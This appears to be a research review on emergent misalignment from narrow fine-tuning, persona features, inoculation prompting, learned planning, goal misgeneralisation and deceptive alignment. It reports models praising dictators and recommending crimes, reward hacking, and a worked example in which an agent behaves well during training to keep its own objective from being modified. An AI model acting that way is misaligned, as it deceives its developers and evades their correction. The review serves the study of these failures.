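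Distillation can also preserve more than the developers intended. In the subliminal-learning experiments, the student picked up a preference for owls, which its teacher had been instructed to have, from number sequences alone. Developers who distil a prompt therefore also need to test the new model on subjects outside the training questions.

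## How narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on subjects that the fine-tuning data didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for wiping out humanity. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

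In the usual test, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled text. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of the GPT-4o answers were misaligned, but only 6% were on 48 pre-registered ones (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

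Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and any explanation has to account for why the code's apparent purpose matters.

### Fine-tuning, reward and prompts

Insecure code is not especially effective at causing emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and 17 to 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on good answers from the same fields almost never gave misaligned ones. Harmless answers that express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos,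 can also cause some emergent misalignment.

In reinforcement learning, a model may discover a way to cheat without anyone writing bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues got the effect from supervised fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking in otherwise harmless tasks. The models learned similar behaviour in both experiments, but only the first shows that a model can become broadly misaligned through rewards for its own outputs. Neither result can be ranked against the 20% for insecure code unless the models answer the same questions and the same judge scores them.

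A prompt can produce broad misbehaviour without any training. Afonin and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, got misaligned answers 2 to 17% of the time by putting medical or security examples in the prompt, but insecure code examples produced none. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of the prompt matter. It showed eight pieces of harmful advice to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. The table compares its results with those from fine-tuning.

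| Route | Model | Narrow material | Misaligned answers | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples of insecure code | 20% | 8 selected |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | The same | 6% | 48 pre-registered |
| Fine-tuning | Four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters or slightly fewer | 5,400 harmful answers in one field | 17 to 35% | The same 8 |
| Prompt, as earlier answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 pieces of risky financial advice | 29% | 35 on unrelated subjects |
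| Prompt, as documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | The same | 1% | The same 35 |

Advice on extreme sports gave almost the same two figures as financial advice. Harmful answers in the question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt labelled them as bad examples, so the layout was not responsible. When the prompt told the model to continue in the same style, even the documents produced misaligned answers 68% of the time. Harmless documents with the same instruction did not, so the effect required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

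Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps between the two presentations, and several other models showed none. Gemini must already have been able to produce this broad misbehaviour, because the eight examples changed none of its weights.

### A character the model already had

One explanation, the persona account, starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of people. Later training makes it usually respond as a helpful assistant. A malicious or careless author is more likely than such an assistant to offer insecure code without a warning. Fine-tuning on such code could therefore lower the loss by strengthening the model's representation of that kind of author, which would affect its answers on every subject. The persona account also explains the security course result, because a helpful teacher might write the same code.

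Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI supported this account in 2025 by finding a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that could increase or reduce emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in their four open models. They compared each sparse-autoencoder feature's average activation in a model trained on harmful answers with its average in one trained on good answers. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were more active after training on harmful answers, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity were less active.

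The researchers then added selected features to models that had not learned harmful answers. About a fifth of these features caused emergent misalignment. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that is normally active during requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Adding it made the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changed features had almost no effect. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

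These experiments show that single features can control the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning normally works through them. How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering, and some features that caused misalignment in one model did not remove it from the fine-tuned version.

The origin of the features is also uncertain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that activated them and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on people's answers to chemistry questions, and the most downvoted answers caused more of it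 than the most upvoted. Together, these results suggest that the form of the data matters more than whether a machine wrote it. Liu and colleagues' results with prompts are consistent with this, since harmful text had much more effect when presented as the assistant's own answers than as something to read.

### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf tested the persona account by preventing an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from using the relevant directions in its activations while it learned. He found these directions before any harmful fine-tuning by giving the model the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. The main directions of difference were similar across four unrelated subjects,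 including code.

If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the following operation removes them from an activation vector $h$:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and the only direction to remove is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Nadaf removed directions this way at every forward pass while fine-tuning on bad advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
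|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, add the persona directions at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment. When the persona directions were removed only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misaligned answers disappeared, so the directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards.

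This is the strongest evidence for the persona account, because Nadaf chose the directions in advance and intervened both ways. But it comes from only one model, with 14 billion parameters. The narrow behaviour also disappeared, with the share of answers giving the bad advice the model had been trained to give falling from 90% to zero. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all, in which case there was nothing to spread to other subjects. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may not date from pretraining. And the random directions matched the persona directions in number but not in how much of the model's activity they accounted for.

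This model also did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' central comparison. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first gradient step favoured misaligned answers slightly more with the insecure code, by about 7% of the effect that both datasets shared. But ordinary chat data produced a larger first step in the same direction than insecure code did, so this measure is a weak test of what distinguishes bad data.

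Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing persona directions during training also reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. But in one of their experiments, pushing the activations away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensated for the push, and the compensation remained.

Separate fine-tuning runs may also rely on some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards misaligned answers, and three heads were among the top five in every copy. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9%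 to 22.9% in the medical one. Restoring random heads from the same layers had little or no effect. The final test used only nine questions, and all three copies started from the same weights, so this does not show that different models share a circuit.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They asked models to play 100 characters and answer a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. Answers also varied more when the same character got the same question again. Training on secure code produced much of the same change, but the change was larger with insecure code in all four model families.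 A shift to one bad character would not obviously make the other characters more extreme and erratic, so even if the persona account is right, it may be incomplete.

### Similarity to the training data

If fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil character, it should misbehave about equally on any question that allows it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found instead that models misbehaved more on questions resembling their training data. They measured resemblance in the original model, before any harmful training. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector for a question $x$ and $\mu$ is the average vector for the training questions, the distance is

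$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\bigl(a(x), \mu\bigr)$$

Among 822 questions from real users, those at a greater distance tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The scores were averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes noise, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. For all of the four datasets except insecure code, the closest questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful.

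The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on the usual questions. The original insecure-code dataset may have a weak effect in many models because it looks less like the test questions than medical advice does.

Results from Olmo 3.1 32B also challenge the idea of a single direction for misalignment. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was close to zero. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf found that code shared most of its persona directions with other subjects, but this does not directly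 conflict with the Olmo results, because he studied another model and took the directions from descriptions of a speaker instead of from fine-tuned models.

Li and colleagues reject a general evil persona as the explanation, partly because instructing models to be evil produced a different pattern from fine-tuning. With an evil system prompt, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmful answers averaged only −0.08. But it varied widely between models, from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, and fine-tuning Olmo gave nearly the same value as prompting it. A persona could also be stronger on some questions than on others. If fine-tuning links a harmful persona to questions like those in the training data, we would expect more misbehaviour close to that data under either account.

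### Why the lesson is not confined to its subject

To give bad financial advice and leave everything else unchanged, a model would have to learn both the bad behaviour and its limits, and a dataset of only financial questions gives no information about the limits. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that compared this narrow solution with a general one, in which the model misbehaves on other topics too, and found the general one more efficient and more stable.

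A small example shows how gradient descent could favour the general solution. Suppose a model's logit for giving bad advice is $-6 + cg + f$ on financial questions and $-6 + cg$ on all others. The weight $g$ affects every subject, $f$ affects only finance, and $c$ is the strength of the general direction that pretraining has left in the model. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives bad advice 0.2% of the time. The gradient for $g$ is always $c$ times the gradient for $f$, which means that $g = cf$ throughout training. If training stops when the financial logit reaches 2, the results are:

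| Strength $c$ | Part of the change that affects every subject | Bad advice on finance | Bad advice on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 88% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 88% | 60% |

All three models have learned the narrow task equally well. When a small change to a general direction has a large effect, training mostly changes that direction. On this view, the persona account and the account based on ease of learning are compatible, because a persona already formed in pretraining would be such a direction. The example also implies that training on good answers on other subjects would limit what the model learns to the narrow task, since those answers would push $g$ back down.

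Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule does not reward a narrow solution over a broad one, so another method might still find one.

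### Training for too long

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is mostly a result of overtraining. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and used 240 unfinished sentences to compare each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds.

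They also saved checkpoints every few steps. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment was still close to that of the secure copy. Its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping at the last checkpoint before it appeared would have kept an average of 93% of the final task performance, though only 75% and 87% in the two worst cases. OpenAI did not provide checkpoints for GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept nearly all of its task performance.

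The small example above behaves similarly. With $c = 1$, raising the financial logit from 4 to 6 increases the rate of bad financial advice only from 98% to 99.8%, but increases the rate of bad advice on other subjects from 27% to 50%. A score for the narrow task can level off while the weights keep moving in the same direction. This would also reconcile late misalignment with Nadaf's finding that the first step already slightly favours misaligned answers, because the probabilities can shift for some time before a model often gives answers that a judge would mark as misaligned.

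Early stopping is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not explain why more training makes a model misaligned instead of just worse at other tasks. On medical data, it avoided misalignment in only 67% of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a checkpoint as safe if they found no statistically significant difference from the secure copy, which could miss a small effect. Their finding that the effect is rare in smaller models applies mainly to insecure code, because Vetter and colleagues produced it in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters using harmful advice.

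### Changing what the data implies

If emergent misalignment depends on what bad answers suggest about their author, giving the model another reason for those answers should reduce it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction before testing the model. Wichers and colleagues (2025) proposed the method at about the same time in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*.

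It may work because a token that the model already expects adds little to the gradient of the next-token loss. If the instruction raises the probability of a malicious token from 0.01 to 0.8, the push towards that token falls by about four fifths. Because the instruction already accounts for most of the malice, training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

In GPT-4.1, the same instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. The method could also separate two traits that always occurred together in the training data. After training on answers in capitalised Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", a model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

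The meaning of the instruction affects whether it works as inoculation, which is evidence that the model did not only learn to misbehave whenever the instruction was present. In Tan and colleagues' controls, an irrelevant string or a neutral sentence about writing code was present throughout training. A model could have tied its behaviour to either just as easily, but neither prevented emergent misalignment, while a description of the code's hidden errors did. In a further experiment, the researchers first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. These results support the idea that a model generalises from what its data implies.

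Tan and colleagues interpret the security course in Betley and colleagues' control as a form of inoculation, since it also makes the insecure code unsurprising. Some system prompts, such as one stating that the model writes insecure code, can still bring out broad misalignment in both the inoculated models and the models trained on educational code.

Part of the behaviour remains tied to the training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against training data that made other models identify as Hitler, using an instruction that asked for answers a well-known person from the 20th century might have given. After training, none of the models identified as Hitler without the instruction, but they did in 90% of answers when the researchers put it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026)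 reports that a prompt is more likely to restore the suppressed behaviour if it produces activations close to those of the inoculation instruction. Such a prompt works much like the trigger of an unintended backdoor.

Developers can also teach this distinction before they fine-tune on the bad data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does this in an extra training stage after pretraining. After fine-tuning on risky advice, 17% of the model's answers on other subjects were misaligned, compared with 41% without the extra stage. On those subjects, the extra stage worked about as well as inoculation prompting, and neither removed the effect completely.

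### What a single rate leaves out

Most of these studies report a single rate of misaligned answers, often measured on the original eight questions. The rate can change with the choice of judge or threshold, and a model that has lost general ability may look misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also shows that models with the same rate can behave very differently.

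Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It leaves out items from the subject a model was fine-tuned on and reports general ability separately. If a behaviour's rate was $r_0$ before fine-tuning and $r_1$ afterwards, its score is the share of the possible increase that took place:

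$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. The usual rate from the eight questions correlated strongly with the average change across behaviours (rank correlation 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

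Deception accounted for 63% of the largest differences, but the formula may exaggerate these because it scores the same rise higher when the starting rate is higher. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.50, while a rise from 10% to 30% scores only 0.22. Before fine-tuning, the models already behaved deceptively on 46 to 70% of the relevant items. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences between models could come from the random seed.

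Model size did not clearly predict which models were most affected, in contrast to Schreiber and Goldstein's results with insecure code. The average score ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B. The low score may not mean that Qwen3.8-27B is robust, because three quarters of its layers process sequences without ordinary attention, and the low-rank updates left the sequence-processing part of those layers unchanged.

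## Whether training produces internal search and goals

A programmer can write a chess engine that searches by trying out moves, scoring the resulting positions and picking the best move. Training might build a similar search inside a network, along with a criterion for scoring the results, without anyone intending either. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called such a network a mesa-optimiser and argued that its criterion might differ from the one used in training.

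### From training to search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and its objective, the loss or the expected reward, is called the base objective. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network's objective is called the mesa-objective.

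Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, and it only has to work well in training. Suppose agents are rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things earns as much reward as one that seeks doors, until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the developers want.

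They expect varied environments to favour search. In their simplified model, training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the remaining options, on $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$ bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

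The table shows the best choice of $x$ for $P = 10{,}000$ and an invented cost of $f(x) = x^2$.

| Situations | Best $x$ | Bits per situation from tuning | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Search hardly helps with two situations, but it doubles the total with 200. A bias towards simple solutions could also favour search, since a short program that solves any maze may be simpler than a list of turns for one long maze. Memory helps too, because a search has to store intermediate results.

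Other conditions make search less likely to develop. Fixed rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, and a penalty on computing time favours heuristics worked out during training. Gradient descent also has to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be useless. Induction heads show that training can assemble parts that are useful only together, but a general search would need many more parts.

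### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without a hand-written search would have to learn something like one to play chess well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's hand-written search, so the network had to choose each move in one pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Its developers had trained it on games from an earlier model that used search, so imitating the results of a search lowered its loss.

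The network has a separate position for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token. Jenner and colleagues looked for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They therefore looked on h4 for information about this third move.

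They then replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, doing this to the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares without a special role averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 when the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third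 move's square. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose its current one. But Jenner and colleagues selected difficult positions and followed only one line of play, while a search would compare several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network finds the correct solution but loses it before its final output. It argues that learned priors override the look-ahead, so a network can contain a useful algorithm and still not follow its result.

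### Editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes. Its recurrent network does three rounds of computation before each action and has no built-in model of how actions change the game.

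The researchers used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an unworkable route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

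To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

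| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better on average than random vectors in every case, though the results for random vectors varied widely. During training, plans became easier to decode as the agent began to benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, which found that agents of this type improve with more computation.

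The evidence for a mesa-optimiser is stronger in this agent than in the chess network, because the agent forms plans, seems to revise bad ones and acts on the result. However, the evidence that it evaluates plans consists mostly of examples. Bush and colleagues also did not find the criterion it uses to rank plans.

### Planned words in language models

Language models can choose a word before they write it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features altered the last word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features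 in only about half of the poems they studied.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but this is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next even if it did not know the answer.

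They tested both effects in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" would follow. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, strengthening those features made "an" more likely. Strengthening also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models already had part of the mechanism.

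The same models planned less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the resulting second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original second line did, so the models had mostly chosen a rhyme without planning the words leading up to it.

Results from other models also vary. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, based on steering experiments on rhyming and question answering. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the future rhyme could be decoded in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information at the line break.

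Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to promote backward planning. Even if a model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the mistake does not affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, which may make planning more useful. They did not test this.

### Why a plan is not yet a goal

A plan is a set of future steps, while an objective is a criterion for choosing between plans. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, "rabbit" was the target for one line of a poem. Nothing in the results suggests that the model would pursue the same target in another conversation. To show that the model has a general objective, researchers would need to find a criterion that persists across contexts and leads the model to choose suitable actions in unfamiliar ones.

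Evidence from language models so far suggests that they use separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for choosing "an" and for completing couplets, and describe planning abilities as piecemeal. Even a transformer that performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt may only be reducing its error on those examples. Sawant and Krejčí warn that explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small is still far from explaining planning or deception in frontier systems.

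Search may not be the right thing to look for. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning does not require search, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. A collection of heuristics could push consistently towards one outcome, and a network could search well in one game without pursuing any goal outside that game.

### The coin at the right-hand end

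An agent can skilfully do the wrong thing whether or not it searches. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than the intended goal.

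The agent missed fewer coins when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the same basic failure, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent collected coins anywhere in the level, so a small amount of variation was enough to separate getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

The original agent may have had the goal of reaching the end, or it may only have learned to move right and avoid hazards. It may also have had a weak tendency to approach coins. *CoinRun* (2023) notes that its standard agent outperformed a baseline by 3.63%, but suggests that the agent might only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. The table shows how further tests could distinguish between these three descriptions.

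| Description of the agent | Coin in the middle | Only route to the end first leads left | Mirrored level, coin at the left end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | Collects it | Follows the route if the coin is at the end | Goes left |
| Seeks the far end of the level | May pass it | Follows the route | Goes left |
| Moves right and avoids hazards | May pass it | Gets stuck | Stays on the right |

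A failure on mirrored levels would be ambiguous, since the network might not recognise the unfamiliar images. Researchers could get better evidence by changing the agent's internal representation of where the level ends. If the agent seeks the end, it should find a sensible route to the new location.

### Good behaviour for instrumental reasons

The CoinRun agent did well in training because the wrong rule happened to earn the reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, called deceptive alignment, in which a system does well because it expects training to change its objective if it does badly.

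In their example, an agent can go to corner A or corner B in each of five episodes. The base objective favours A, but the agent's own objective is to reach B as often as possible across the episodes. Training can change the agent after each of the first two episodes, but not later. If the agent goes to B at once, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that has all this information and plans well will choose A until training ends.

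The example depends on three conditions. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, or it would gain nothing by waiting. The agent must know, at least roughly, that training is selecting for a particular objective. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

The planning experiments do not establish any of these conditions. The chess network chooses one move from one position, and the Sokoban plans concern the current level. Language models can learn about training from their data, which makes the knowledge condition easier to meet. Remarks about evaluation increased during OpenAI's experimental run, which is weak evidence that such knowledge can become more prominent but does not show that the model had a lasting objective to protect.

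Hubinger and colleagues also argue that most objectives that fit the training data differ from the base objective on some other inputs. If a system starts to behave well for instrumental reasons, training does little more to correct its objective, so a wrong one may become fixed. But how likely training is to produce a wrong objective depends on how easily gradient descent reaches each objective and how many weight settings implement it, not just on how many wrong objectives are possible. Hubinger and colleagues note that deceptive alignment may require more computation, which could make training less likely to produce it.

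### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) raises another objection, arguing that reward shapes a network's computations but does not automatically become something the network seeks. The policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. In CoinRun, that computation could be a tendency to move right.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would meet this definition if it reliably chose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient training, such as PPO.

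*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states from success metrics. Training can use reward as the metric to shape an agent's target states, and the agent can pursue those states after training without receiving any reward. Turner's argument therefore weakens the case that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it does not rule out reward-seeking, since training can also strengthen reasoning about the grader.

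Turner also criticises dividing alignment into inner and outer parts. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a summary of his essay, he objects to writing a near-perfect objective and then making an AI care only about it. A trained system might instead have several motives that depend on context, and developers could try to shape these without first writing a complete objective.

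According to the persona account, a language model's apparent goal may instead belong to the character the model is currently imitating. The effects of persona directions on emergent misalignment support this for some behaviours. If the account is right, the model may not have one true goal, although later training could make one character very stable. *From personas to intentions* discusses reconstructing a model's implicit constitution from its behaviour, explanations and internal traces, probably one behaviour at a time.

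Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more general way to predict a model's motivations, called the behavioural selection model. The idea is that a pattern of thought becomes more influential if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Several motives can cause such behaviour equally well. A model might seek reward for its own sake, behave well to pursue a hidden long-term goal, or have a mixture of narrower drives.

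When two motives lead to exactly the same reward, selection by reward does not favour either. But small differences can add up over time. Suppose 82% of the responses from one motive are rewarded, and 80% of those from another. If each round of training keeps only the rewarded responses and the model learns to match them exactly, the odds of the first motive grow by 2.5% each round, so its share could rise from 1% to about 11% in 100 rounds. To make an actual prediction, researchers would need to know how common each motive was at the start, how much compute it takes, and whether gradient descent can strengthen it separately.

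### Observations that would separate these views

Researchers can't tell from a model's performance in ordinary training which of these accounts is correct, because all of them can predict high reward. The accounts differ in how they predict the model will respond to interventions and unfamiliar situations.

| Account | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A general learned objective | Editing one internal criterion changes which plans the model chooses across many tasks, including new ones |
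| Reward as the goal | The model chooses reward over the task, and still does so when reward comes from a new source |
| Context-dependent drives | Different edits control behaviour in different contexts, and no single criterion explains them all |
| A predicted character | Changing the character changes the apparent goals across many tasks but leaves the model's skills intact |
| Deceptive alignment | Good behaviour depends on the model expecting further training, and removing that expectation reveals the same goal in many contexts |

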